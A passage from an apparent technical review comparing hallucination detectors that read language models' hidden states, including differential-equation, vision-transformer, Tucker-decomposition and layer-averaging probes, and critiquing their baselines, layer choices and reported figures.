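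The high scores on these data sets, up to 0.97, therefore don't show how well the method would perform on a model's own answers. They also leave little room for improvement, so a small lead here doesn't prove that the equations add little in general.

There seems to be no independent replication of either experiment. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) lists all three equations as baselines for its own detector, which summarises the hidden states at 32 depths and scores above 0.98 on HaluEval and TriviaQA. But Alvi and colleagues appear to have reused the numbers published by Li, Geng and colleagues, since 51 of the 52 figures for the equations and the ten other baselines match to the decimal. The comparison is especially unreliable for TriviaQA, because Alvi and colleagues had the small model Gemma-2-2B write the wrong answers, so their detector and the baselines were probably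 tested on different texts.

### Does a better layer close the gap?

A last-layer probe is a weak opponent, since middle layers often do better. Li, Geng and colleagues checked this on one combination, the statements about companies with Vicuna-13B, which has 40 layers:

| Layer | SAPLMA | MIND | Probe@Exact | ODE | CDE | SDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.694 | 0.700 | 0.667 | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.736 |
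| 20 | 0.705 | 0.703 | 0.691 | 0.739 | 0.817 | 0.738 |
| 24 | 0.710 | 0.713 | 0.688 | 0.740 | 0.802 | 0.724 |
| 28 | 0.681 | 0.689 | 0.675 | 0.724 | 0.789 | 0.740 |
| Last | 0.682 | 0.698 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.798 | 0.723 |

Moving SAPLMA from the last layer to layer 24, the best layer in hindsight, raises its score by 0.028. The controlled equation at the last layer still scores 0.088 higher, so its lead is unlikely to be due to a poor choice of layer for SAPLMA. This comparison is fairer than those reported for CLAP and ICR Probe, neither of which included a best-layer probe.

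For the other two equations, the choice of layer matters more. MIND at layer 24 comes within 0.016 of the ordinary equation at the last layer and within 0.010 of the stochastic one. These differences are too small to interpret with so few test statements. The sweep also covers only one model, Vicuna-13B, and one topic, companies. SAPLMA did better on that topic with Vicuna-13B than with any of the other five models, so the gap may have been easier to narrow here than elsewhere.

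### Can a last token hide an earlier error?

Li, Geng and colleagues explain the contrast between the two experiments by how the texts in each differ. They argue that if two statements differ by one word in the middle and end in the same way, their hidden states at the last token will be nearly identical, and a classifier that reads only that token will miss the difference. In the question-answering sets, the texts differ so much that a classifier can tell them apart from the last token alone.

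The evidence in the HD-NDEs paper is mostly visual. The paper reduces the hidden states for one right and one wrong answer to a single number per token and plots the two curves, which separate in the middle and meet again at the end. It also plots the last-token states of many texts in two dimensions. True and false scientific statements overlap heavily, while right and wrong answers from TruthfulQA form clearer groups.

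Such plots can mislead because PCA keeps the directions with the most variation and discards the rest. Hidden states may vary little along a direction that separates true from false, but a probe with access to all 4,096 numbers could still find it. Attention also copies information forward, so the state at "sun" can contain the fact that "doesn't" came earlier. SAPLMA's average of 0.618 is better evidence for the HD-NDEs paper's account than the plots, since it shows that a trained probe did poorly at extracting the difference.

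Probe@Exact reads the token where the answer appears, so it should recover much of what a probe on the last token misses. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* cites earlier work in which reading that token brought substantial gains. But on the edited statements, Probe@Exact beat SAPLMA by only 0.012. It may have read the wrong token. A statement has no separate answer, so Li, Geng and colleagues used "key tokens", without giving a rule for choosing them. In "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the key token could be "doesn't", "orbit" or "sun".

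The same example suggests that the gain could come from detecting negation instead of falsehood. If GPT-4o often made true statements false by adding a negation, a detector could score well by looking for words like "doesn't", and one that reads every token would find them most easily. Language models represent negation strongly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that in early layers, probes trained to detect truth mainly pick up whether a sentence is affirmative or negated.

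The frequency of negations in the edited data is unknown, and a last-token probe might also detect them. A classifier given only the words would show whether wording alone predicts the labels, but Li, Geng and colleagues did not run one. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports such a check on an older collection of true and false statements, where wording alone predicted the label little better than chance on most sets.

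### The equations or the extra tokens?

Even if their account is right, it supports reading more tokens, which doesn't require a differential equation. HD-NDEs reads every token, whereas each hidden-state baseline in the experiment reads only one. As a control, the experiment should have included a simpler classifier that also reads every token, such as a GRU that reads the 1,024 numbers for each token in turn, or a small network applied to their average or maximum across tokens.

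All of this was feasible in 2025. *What are Models Thinking about?* (February 2025) already lists averaging and taking the maximum over all tokens among its options. A recurrent detector is also easy to build. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes one called HALT, which reads the log-probabilities of successive tokens.

Li, Geng and colleagues justify their choice by citing studies in which neural differential equations outperformed recurrent networks. Much of that literature concerns measurements taken at irregular intervals, such as medical records with gaps, where a continuous model has an obvious advantage. That advantage may not carry over to tokens, which come at regular steps.

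*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) comes closest to the missing control. It tests a network that computes features for every token and keeps the largest value of each feature. On four question-answering benchmarks, this network beat SAPLMA by an average of 0.010 to 0.048, depending on the language model. The controlled equation's lead of 0.027 on question answering falls in the middle of that range. The models and data differ, but plain pooling seems able to produce a gain of this size.

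Pooling doesn't always help, and results depend on the pooling method. In the same experiments, taking the maximum beat averaging in all 12 combinations of model and data set, but SAPLMA beat both on biomedical questions with a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that averaging over tokens worked better than using the last token when tuning a probe for truthfulness, although the candidate layers had first been chosen using averages.

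In two other results, however, combining tokens made probes perform worse. According to *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026), pooling over the answer's tokens made a linear probe 0.9 percentage points less accurate at choosing the right answer to science questions, while exposing more of the answer's wording. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that taking the maximum over tokens lowered AUROC on truthfulness by up to 0.10. But that probe had learned its direction from last tokens only, so the loss isn't evidence against a network trained on all tokens.

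Nobody seems to have tried a pooled or recurrent classifier on the edited statements, where HD-NDEs has its large lead. The controlled differential equation beats the ordinary one by 0.056 on these statements, which is indirect evidence that how a detector uses the tokens matters as well as having access to them. This fits the idea that processing tokens one at a time helps, but a GRU does that too.

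The stochastic equation fits the idea less well. In the printed formula, it receives the tokens only through its starting value, as the ordinary equation does, yet it performs as well as the controlled equation. If the code follows the formula, the full gain doesn't require tracking the text token by token, and it comes from the starting network h, the noise or both. If the code feeds in the tokens at every step, as some versions of neural SDEs do, the result is little evidence either way. On current evidence, the extra tokens are the more likely source of most of the gain, and whether a differential equation has any advantage over a GRU is untested.

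## Classifiers on layer differences and on the full grid of layers and tokens

CLAP uses the hidden states from every layer at a single token, while HD-NDEs uses those from one layer across all tokens. A detector could also use the full grid of layers and tokens. This grid contains far more values than there are labelled answers to train on, so every such detector has to discard most of it.

### Twelve million numbers per answer

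The data set behind *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* stores the full grid for answers from Llama-2-7B. It covers 32 layers, 96 token positions and 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so one answer takes up

32 × 96 × 4,096 = 12,582,912 numbers

or about 25 megabytes at two bytes per number. Fifteen thousand such answers fill almost 380 gigabytes.

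Overfitting is a bigger problem than storage. A linear classifier on the whole grid would have to learn 12.6 million weights from 10,500 training answers, or about 1,200 weights per answer. It could almost certainly fit every training label even if the labels were random, so a perfect score on the training data would not be evidence that it can detect hallucinations. A linear probe on one hidden state has only 4,096 weights and generally can't fit random labels for 10,500 answers. A detector for the full grid therefore needs to compress its input or restrict how it combines the numbers.

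### Five classifiers on the same grid

The researchers behind the data set compared five ways of doing this. They had Llama-2-7B answer questions from SQuAD v2, which supplies a passage with each question. Some passages don't contain the answer, in which case the model should say so. The test therefore uses generated answers, but the labels are noisy because another small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, judged whether the passage supported each answer. The training set had 10,500 answers and the test set had 5,000, which add up to 15,500, but the paper gives the total as 15,000.

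The table shows AUROC for the five classifiers. The last column comes from a separate run on about 10,000 of the training answers:

| Classifier | How it handles the grid | Cross-validation | Test set | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Averages all cells into one vector | 0.756 | 0.744 | 0.953 |
| M1 | Averages over tokens, scores each layer separately and adds the scores | 0.800 | 0.807 | 0.866 |
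| M2 | Applies attention between all cells at once | 0.852 | 0.849 | 0.926 |
| M3 | Applies attention over tokens within each layer, then over layers | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.895 |
| M4 | Applies attention over layers at each token, then over tokens | 0.828 | 0.829 | 0.919 |

The three transformers did better than the two simpler networks, but letting a transformer relate more pairs of cells did not always help. M2 can relate any cell to any other, about 9.4 million pairs in all. M3 is limited to about 300,000 pairs and did equally well. It led by 0.009 on the test set, which is within noise, and M2 was slightly ahead in cross-validation.

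M0 overfitted the most, although it is the simplest design. It scored 0.95 on training data and 0.74 on the test set, a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.04 for M3. Averaging reduces the input to 4,096 numbers but removes all information about layer and token position. The network may have memorised individual answers because it had little else to learn from.

Padding could also have influenced the results, because the researchers filled unused token positions with zeros. If M0's average includes those zeros, short answers have smaller averages, and the classifier can partly infer an answer's length. The transformers could learn the length too.

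The study has no single-layer baseline, so its results can't show whether using more than one layer helped. M3 beat M1 by 0.05, but M3 added attention over both tokens and layers. Training M3's token-level network on one good layer would have separated the two effects.

### ACT-ViT, which treats the grid as an image

*Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) includes the kind of baseline that the SQuAD study lacks. Its detector, ACT-ViT, treats the grid as an image, with tokens along the width and layers along the height. Each cell has thousands of numbers, compared with three for a pixel in a colour photograph. Unlike in LLM Factoscope's activation map, both axes have a meaningful order.

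The detector has three steps:

1. *Max-pooling* reduces the grid to 8 rows and 100 columns. For a model with 32 layers, each row covers four neighbouring layers and keeps the largest value of every coordinate.
2. A linear adapter shortens the vector in each cell, typically to 128 numbers. It applies the same matrix to all cells, and each language model has its own adapter.
3. The detector cuts the grid into rectangular patches, such as all eight rows at one token. A small vision transformer, or ViT, applies attention between the patches.

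For Llama-3-8B, pooling leaves 3.3 million numbers per answer, and the adapter reduces them to about 100,000. It uses one matrix across the whole grid, which keeps the number of weights low. It also puts answers from different language models in the same format, so one transformer can learn from all of them.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested ACT-ViT on answers that three models generated for five tasks. The tasks were TriviaQA, HotpotQA with and without supporting passages, Movies (questions about actors' roles), and IMDB (classifying film reviews as positive or negative). They labeled each answer by comparing it with the reference. Each data set had 10,000 training answers, a fifth of them reserved for validation, and about 10,000 test answers.

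The baseline is a logistic regression probe on a single cell. The researchers trained one for every layer at each of six token positions, the first three and the last three, and used validation data to choose among them. In the table, each cell gives the AUROC of this probe, of ACT-ViT trained on that data set alone, and of ACT-ViT trained on all 15 combinations together:

| Task | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
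|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.799 / 0.836 / 0.843 | 0.797 / 0.813 / 0.827 | 0.806 / 0.880 / 0.876 |
| HotpotQA with passages | 0.668 / 0.658 / 0.702 | 0.706 / 0.700 / 0.723 | 0.750 / 0.764 / 0.783 |
| TriviaQA | 0.800 / 0.834 / 0.843 | 0.811 / 0.843 / 0.856 | 0.871 / 0.910 / 0.910 |
| Movies | 0.749 / 0.788 / 0.796 | 0.836 / 0.832 / 0.848 | 0.932 / 0.946 / 0.951 |
| IMDB | 0.976 / 0.976 / 0.970 | 0.936 / 0.937 / 0.941 | 0.938 / 0.947 / 0.962 |

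With separate training, ACT-ViT beat the probe in 11 of 15 combinations, by 0.019 on average. Joint training raised these figures to 14 and 0.031. The test sets are too large for most of these gains to be noise. But more than a third of the joint detector's lead comes from training data the probe didn't have, so 0.019 is the fairer measure of the design.

For Mistral-7B on HotpotQA, the token position chosen with validation data also happened to be a weaker one for the probe. The probe scored 0.799 there, but 0.827 at the answer's first token. Against the higher score, ACT-ViT's lead with separate training falls from 0.037 to 0.009.

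Bar-Shalom and colleagues also flattened the pooled grid into one long list and trained a plain neural network on it. Even a first layer of 128 units would need about 420 million weights, and there were only 8,000 answers to train on. This network did worse than the single-cell probe in 14 of 15 combinations, by 0.033 on average, even though it received far more information. Overfitting is the most likely reason.

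The experiments don't show whether ACT-ViT's gain comes from reading more layers or more tokens, because Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test a version with one layer and all the tokens. More tokens could help because a wrong name can appear anywhere in an answer, and a probe that reads only the first or last few tokens will sometimes miss it. When they pooled the grid down to 4 rows and 20 columns, ACT-ViT still scored about 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the probe scored 0.806.

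### One layer with all its tokens

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026) later came close to that missing test in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*. They ran ACT-ViT on new data and compared it with their own detector, LOTUS, which reads layers 15 to 23. For every layer and coordinate, LOTUS records the maximum and the 5th and 95th percentiles across the answer's tokens. It also records these percentiles for the change from each layer to the next.

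That still leaves about 176,000 numbers per answer for Llama-3.1-8B. LOTUS compresses them with a *Tucker decomposition*, which shortens the layers and the coordinates separately. If X is the table of maxima, with 9 rows for layers and 4,096 columns for coordinates, then

G = Aᵀ · X · B

where A combines the nine layers into five weighted mixtures and B reduces the 4,096 coordinates to 64. G therefore has 5 × 64 = 320 numbers. LOTUS chooses A and B to preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible, without using any labels. The three sets of measurements together give 896 numbers, which go to a random forest, a classifier that averages the votes of many decision trees.

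Ordinary PCA on the joined layers produces a vector of the same length but requires about 40 times as many learned coefficients. Its AUROC was on average 0.003 lower than the compact form's with all the training questions, and 0.027 lower with a tenth of them. The compact form is therefore most useful when labelled answers are scarce.

Sharma and colleagues also applied PCA to the measurements from the best single layer, again keeping 896 numbers and using the same random forest. TruthfulQA and TyDiQA (questions with a passage that contains the answer) gave the following AUROCs:

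| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5-7B, TyDiQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8B, TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT-ViT | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.891 | 0.794 |
| LOTUS, nine layers | 0.878 | 0.878 | 0.892 | 0.825 |
| Best single layer | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.891 | 0.831 |

The single layer scored only 0.001 below LOTUS on average, and it matched or beat ACT-ViT in all four cases. Its measurements include the change to the next layer, so this is not purely a single-layer test. Reducing LOTUS from five weighted mixtures of the nine layers to one also made little difference, lowering its AUROC by 0.004 on average. Neighbouring layers appear to repeat most of the useful signal.

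The single-layer results in this comparison are slightly too high if Sharma and colleagues picked the best layer by its test score. The data sets are also small, with 817 and 440 questions, which puts a large network like ACT-ViT at a disadvantage. On TriviaQA, with almost 10,000 questions and ten answers to each, ACT-ViT beat LOTUS by 0.011 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.031 with Llama-3.1-8B. There is no single-layer result for TriviaQA to compare with, so reading the full grid may still be worthwhile with that much data.

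The choice of layers still matters for a cross-layer detector. On TruthfulQA with Llama-3.1-8B, LOTUS scored 0.916 with layers 3 to 11, 0.894 with the chosen window of layers 15 to 23, and 0.878 with layers 23 to 31. The 0.038 difference between the best and worst of these is larger than most of the gains from reading several layers.

Joint training also worked less well in this study than in the original one. A jointly trained ACT-ViT scored 0.022 to 0.051 lower than separately trained ones on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA.

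### Repeated questions and harder comparisons

Sharma and colleagues sampled ten answers per question, which let them measure two effects that can inflate a detector's score. One is overlap between the training and test data. A random split of the answers, with three quarters for training, puts about 94% of the questions on both sides. The detector can then recognise a question from training and base its prediction on the earlier answers. This split raised LOTUS's AUROC by 0.024 to 0.119 and ACT-ViT's by 0.008 to 0.053. All the results above come from splits that keep each question on one side.

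A detector could also score well by recognizing hard questions, and CLAP's pooled scores could not rule this out. When the researchers compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, LOTUS scored between 0.81 and 0.88 on TruthfulQA and TyDiQA, and ACT-ViT scored between 0.79 and 0.84. Both detectors can therefore tell right answers from wrong ones when the question is the same.

### What layer differences add

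LOTUS also makes it possible to test layer differences as inputs. The difference x_(l+1) − x_l is what one layer adds to the residual stream. Neighbouring hidden states share most of their content, so a classifier might find a small signal more easily in their difference.

For a single token, however, the difference contains no information that the two states don't already contain. A linear classifier with weights w on the difference computes

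w · (x_(l+1) − x_l) = w · x_(l+1) − w · x_l

so a classifier that receives both states can learn the same thing. The reverse is not true. The differences alone omit the starting state, and anything that was already in the stream before the first chosen layer is lost.

The results fit this reasoning. Across two models and four data sets, LOTUS scored 0.011 lower on average than the full detector when it used only the differences, and 0.001 lower when it used only the percentiles of the hidden states. Adding the differences and the maxima to those percentiles therefore barely improved the score. Sharma and colleagues describe the three sets of measurements as complementary, but their averages give little support for that. The test covered only middle layers and summaries over tokens, so differences could still help in another design.

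### DRIFT, a single-layer detector with a misleading name

*DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe with a large network that reads one intermediate layer. It does not compare layers, although its full name, Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness, suggests that it does. An unrelated probe is also called DRIFT.

The network is a small transformer that reads the hidden states of all tokens at the chosen layer. One version uses only the question, so it can run before the model starts its answer. The other also uses the answer, which raised AUROC by 0.044 on average. Reading all the tokens seems to help only a little. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, the transformer scored 0.008 higher than a simpler network that reads only the last token.

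Bhatnagar and colleagues tested DRIFT on answers from Llama 2 7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, which GPT-4o labeled. Three of the four data sets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions, contain open questions, and the fourth, MMLU-Pro, is a multiple-choice exam on professional subjects. DRIFT had the highest AUROC in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and data set. The exceptions were Llama 2 and Gemma-3 on MMLU-Pro. Bhatnagar and colleagues used the best-performing layer for every method and mention no separate data for choosing it, so all the scores may be slightly too high.

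HaloScope was the strongest single-layer baseline. DRIFT's version with answers beat the better of HaloScope's two versions by 0.060 on average. The claimed gain of up to 13 points comes from Natural Questions with Qwen2.5-7B, where DRIFT scored 0.83 and HaloScope 0.70 when both read only the question. With answers included, DRIFT's lead there was 0.026.

HaloScope is a weak baseline because it looks for a pattern in unlabelled answers, while DRIFT learns from answers labelled for correctness, about 31,000 in all for TriviaQA. The other baseline, semantic entropy, does not need labels either. Much of DRIFT's lead could therefore come from the labels, and a linear probe trained on the same layer and labels might do nearly as well.

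The baseline results may also contain a copying error. HaloScope's scores with answers are identical for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B on two data sets, 0.8584 on Natural Questions and 0.7756 on MMLU-Pro. Two different models are very unlikely to match to four decimal places twice. DRIFT's lead on Natural Questions with Gemma-3 is only 0.002 and depends on one of these scores.

### DRIFT's overhead and routing

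Bhatnagar and colleagues report that DRIFT needs less than 0.1% of the computation for generating a single token. That seems too low for the version they used, whose transformers have between 4 and 30 million parameters. A transformer performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. On a 15-token question, the smallest one would therefore need about 120 million operations, or 0.9% of the 14 billion that a 7-billion-parameter model uses per generated token. This is still negligible compared with the computation for generating a whole answer.

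They propose using the detector, DRIFT, as a router. The default model starts answering while DRIFT scores the question. If the risk of a hallucination looks low, the user gets the answer without delay. Otherwise the system passes the question to a stronger model or looks up documents.

They did not run such a system, but they measured the default model's accuracy on the questions that DRIFT rates as safe. For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, accuracy was 85.7% on all questions, 91.6% without the riskiest fifth, and 97.7% on the safest 40%. These figures are hard to reconcile with others in the paper. According to the paper's label counts, the model answered only 56.7% of TriviaQA questions correctly. The paper also reports an average accuracy of 0.875 along the curve of accuracy against the share of questions kept, but the published points imply about 0.95.

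Even if the figures are correct, the benefit of routing would depend on how often the stronger model correctly answers questions that the weaker one gets wrong. If both models lack the same obscure fact, sending the question to the stronger one adds cost without improving the answer.

### MultiHaluDet, which summarises every layer

MultiHaluDet, the detector from Alvi and colleagues, has the highest scores of any method in this section, up to 0.986 on the English data, which they also translated into three other languages. At each of 32 sampled layers, it takes the hidden state of the last token and the average over all tokens, and keeps only simple statistics such as length, mean, spread and the share of values near zero.

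Shuffling the coordinates of a hidden state doesn't change these statistics, so MultiHaluDet discards most of the information that ordinary probes use to find a direction separating true from false. It adds features from the next-word probabilities and from how the hidden-state vector's length grows with depth.

The detector then uses a *multi-scale attention* module, which averages neighbouring layers over windows of several sizes and learns how much weight to give each size. A six-layer transformer processes the sequence of layers. Alvi and colleagues train five copies of this network, each on four fifths of the training data, and use each copy to compute features for the answers in the remaining fifth. This step, called *out-of-fold stacking*, prevents the next stage from training on features of answers that the network has memorised. Six standard classifiers use these features to score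 each answer, and a logistic regression combines their scores.

The table compares the full detector with the strongest baseline that reads only one layer, which is always one of the HD-NDEs equations, and with reduced versions of itself:

| Detector | HaluEval, Mistral-7B | HaluEval, Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | TriviaQA, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single-layer baseline | 0.954 | 0.928 | 0.851 | 0.837 |
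| MultiHaluDet | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| Final layer only | 0.933 | 0.937 | 0.926 | 0.930 |
| Without multi-scale attention | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.908 | 0.913 |
| Without stacking | 0.887 | 0.893 | 0.874 | 0.882 |

The margin over the baseline is between 0.030 and 0.146, but the baseline figures, apparently reused from the HD-NDEs paper, make it unreliable.

Both data sets are supplied-answer tests. In the TriviaQA version, only the wrong answers come from Gemma-2-2B, so the detector could partly learn to recognize which answers the model wrote. Alvi and colleagues mention only the question and the candidate answer when they describe the prompt, but their published examples also show a passage containing the correct answer. If the passage was in the prompt, the task was much easier than recalling a fact. A score of 0.98 from statistics that ignore direction suggests right and wrong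 answers differ in some coarse way, such as length or style.

The version with only the final layer is a better test of how much the other layers add, because it uses the same data. Its AUROC was 0.052 lower on average, a larger loss than one would expect from the LOTUS results. But this version uses only a few statistics from the final layer, which are a poor substitute for the layer's full hidden state. A probe on all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state of a good middle layer might recover much of the loss.

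Among the reduced versions, the detector with all 32 depths but no multi-scale attention did worse than the one with only the final layer. This is odd because multi-scale attention combines neighbouring layers, so it has nothing to combine when there is only one. Removing it should therefore not hurt more than removing all the other layers. Stacking had the largest effect, about 0.10, so the way Alvi and colleagues trained and combined the classifiers contributed more to the final score than the additional layers did.

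## A re-test against well-tuned single-layer probes

Most papers on cross-layer detectors compare them with a probe on the last layer or on an unspecified layer. Lee and colleagues made a single-layer probe as strong as they could and compared other detectors with it. They trained the detectors on the same stored hidden states, so differences in score can't come from different texts.

Lee and colleagues used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The data came from TruthfulQA (4,135 examples), the dialogue part of HaluEval (20,000) and FaithDial (5,848), a set of conversations whose replies should stick to a given source. All three are supplied-answer tests. The probes read the last token, and most scores come from five-fold cross-validation, which splits each data set into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four.

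They balanced the two labels in each part but do not mention keeping all answers to the same question in the same part. TruthfulQA has about five answers per question, often close paraphrases, so a detector could do well partly because it was trained on similar answers. This may have raised all detectors' scores on that data set.

### The mean shift

The *mean shift* δ at a layer is the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers minus the average for the correct ones. The simplest probe scores an answer by how far its hidden state lies along this vector.

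A better linear classifier often exists. Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, x and y, and that we have four answers of each kind:

| | Hidden states (x, y) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | (5, 4), (4, 5), (2, 1), (1, 2) | (3, 3) |
| Hallucinated | (8, 4), (7, 5), (5, 1), (4, 2) | (6, 3) |

The mean shift is (3, 0), so the simplest probe uses only x. It orders 14 of the 16 pairs correctly, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.875.

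The entry y takes the same four values in both groups, so y alone can't distinguish them. But within each group, x and y rise and fall together, as if some other property of the text, such as its topic, affected both. Subtracting part of y from x removes much of that property's effect on x.

The *covariance matrix* Σ describes how the entries vary together within the groups. Here each entry has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between them is 2. *Linear discriminant analysis* turns this into weights:

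w = Σ⁻¹ δ

In the example, the weights are 3.33 and −2.67, or 5 and −4 after rescaling. The correct answers score 9, 0, 6 and −3 on 5x − 4y, and the hallucinated ones score 24, 15, 21 and 12, so the AUROC is now 1.0.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) prove in *The Geometry of Truth* that logistic regression finds this same direction without computing Σ, if it has unlimited data and both groups have the same covariance.

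They also found that the best direction for classifying statements may be a poor one for influencing the model. They pushed LLaMA-2-13B's hidden states along each direction to make the model treat false statements as true, and then true ones as false. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch, the mean-shift direction scored 0.77 and 0.90 after training on statements about cities. Logistic regression's direction scored only 0.13 and 0.19, although the two classified about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions had similar effects.

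Lee and colleagues saw a similar contrast in a small test on Qwen2.5-7B. Moving hidden states back and forth along the mean shift changed the model's multiple-choice score on TruthfulQA by 0.058, while moving them along the logistic regression direction changed it by at most 0.005. This is some evidence that the shift affects the model's answers and isn't just a by-product that a probe can read.

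### How much the shift explains

The covariance of real hidden states is hard to estimate because they have so many entries. With 4,096 entries, Σ contains 8.4 million distinct numbers, but TruthfulQA provides only about 3,300 training answers at a time. Inverting a noisy estimate makes the noise worse. When Lee and colleagues rescaled the hidden states so that every direction had the same variance, AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.790, probably because this magnified noise in directions that barely vary.

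*Shrinkage* reduces the problem by mixing the estimated matrix with a simpler one that treats the entries as independent. In the example above, an equal mix halves the covariance to 1, which changes the weights to 5 and −2 and lowers the AUROC to 0.94. Shrinkage hurts there because we know the covariance exactly, but it usually helps when there are thousands of entries and few answers.

The table gives average AUROC over the nine combinations of model and data set:

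| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Any direction except the mean shift | 0.499 |
| Mean shift alone | 0.834 |
| Mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty on large weights | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, strong penalty | 0.952 |

Shrinkage closes 73% of the gap between using the mean shift alone and using the best probe. Lee and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent complex structure comes from the difficulty of estimating the covariance.

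Their stronger claim, that the mean shift overwhelmingly dominates the signal, depends on the measure used. The shift alone achieves 74% of the best probe's margin over guessing, but it puts 166 of 1,000 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 48 for the best probe, so a detector that uses only the shift would be much worse in practice.

Lee and colleagues also cite the drop to 0.499 as evidence that detection needs the mean shift, but deleting the shift made that drop almost certain. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE* that a linear classifier trained on two groups with the same average does no better than a constant guess, and deleting the shift makes the averages equal. In the two-entry example, the deletion leaves only y, so the AUROC drops to 0.5 even though y supplied part of the perfect score.

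The shift is also easy to miss, because it accounts for less than 3% of the variation between hidden states. On TruthfulQA, a classifier scored 0.795 using the five directions with the most variation and 0.926 using five directions chosen using the labels. This supports the objection to the HD-NDEs paper's use of PCA plots to judge hidden states.

### Neural networks on one layer

The theorem in *LEACE* covers only linear classifiers. A neural network could still separate two groups with the same average, for example if the hallucinated answers were more spread out. Lee and colleagues trained a small network on the hidden state at the best layer, and its AUROC was within 0.002 of logistic regression's in all nine combinations.

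Aiersilan found much the same in *quantised* models, which store each parameter in about 4 bits instead of the usual 16 to fit on a cheap graphics card. At every layer of three such models, Aiersilan trained a linear probe and a multilayer probe, which has several layers of its own but still reads only one layer of the language model. The best scores of the two kinds of probe differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and data set, and by at most 0.005 in ten of them.

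Aiersilan's test sets had only about 80 answers each, so an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. A tie on so few answers can't rule out a small advantage for the multilayer probe. Lee and colleagues used 10 to 50 times as much data, which makes their tie stronger evidence. Neither experiment shows whether a network could find useful combinations of values from different layers.

### The baseline's penalty and layer

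Logistic regression with an L2 penalty chooses its weights to minimise

C × (total prediction error) + ½ (w_1² + w_2² + … + w_d²)

where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The second term discourages large weights, and a small C makes it matter more. Many researchers leave C at 1.0, a common default. Lee and colleagues found that 0.001 worked best in a test on Qwen2.5-7B.

They measured the effect of this setting on the instruction-tuned versions of the three models:

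| Layer | C = 1.0 | C = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.889 | 0.921 |
| Best | 0.935 | 0.957 |

At the last layer, the stronger penalty alone adds 0.032. Changing the layer as well brings the gain to 0.068. LayerMix, Lee and colleagues' cross-layer detector, scored 0.960 on these models. A paper that compared LayerMix only with the default probe on the last layer could therefore report a gain of 0.071, even though a tuned single-layer probe achieves 0.068 of it.

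SAPLMA seems to have similar problems. Lee and colleagues' version, also placed at the best layer, averaged 0.919 on the base models. Their other small network averaged 0.952 at the same layer, so the language model's hidden states can't explain the gap of 0.033. Zhang and colleagues' average lead over SAPLMA was smaller, about 0.025. This doesn't prove that their SAPLMA baseline had the same weakness, but a better-trained network might have removed the lead.

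With 200 or fewer labelled answers, a classifier restricted to three directions chosen with the labels did better than the strongly regularised probe on full hidden states. With 500, the probe did better.

### LayerMix

Lee and colleagues designed LayerMix to use several layers without any complicated way of combining them:

1. For every layer, train logistic regression with C = 0.001 and estimate its AUROC by cross-validation within the training data.
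2. Keep the five layers with the highest estimates.
3. Train a separate probe on each of them, using all the training data.
4. Average the five probabilities for each new answer.

If the five probes score an answer 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, LayerMix scores it 0.76. With 5,000 examples, choosing the layers takes about 30 seconds on one graphics processor, and training the final probes takes another five seconds.

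The chosen layers are usually neighbours. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA they were layers 17 to 21, each with a cross-validated AUROC above 0.93. The number of layers hardly matters. LayerMix averages 0.952 with three or ten layers, 0.953 with seven and 0.954 with five. Choosing five layers by the distance between the class averages, measured in standard deviations, gives 0.943. That rule tends to pick scattered layers and does worse than a single good layer.

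### The detectors on the same hidden states

The main comparison averages over the three base models:

| Detector | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| Probe on the middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| Probe on the best layer | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| Average of probes on all layers | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
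| LayerMix | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |
| CLAP | 0.896 | 0.953 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| ICR Probe | 0.567 | 0.628 | 0.540 | 0.578 |

Moving from the last layer to the best one adds 0.034. (The published average for the last layer seems slightly too high. Its three scores average 0.916, which would make the gain 0.036.) Combining layers with LayerMix adds another 0.002. Using the middle layer, with no search, provides about two-thirds of the gain from choosing the best layer.

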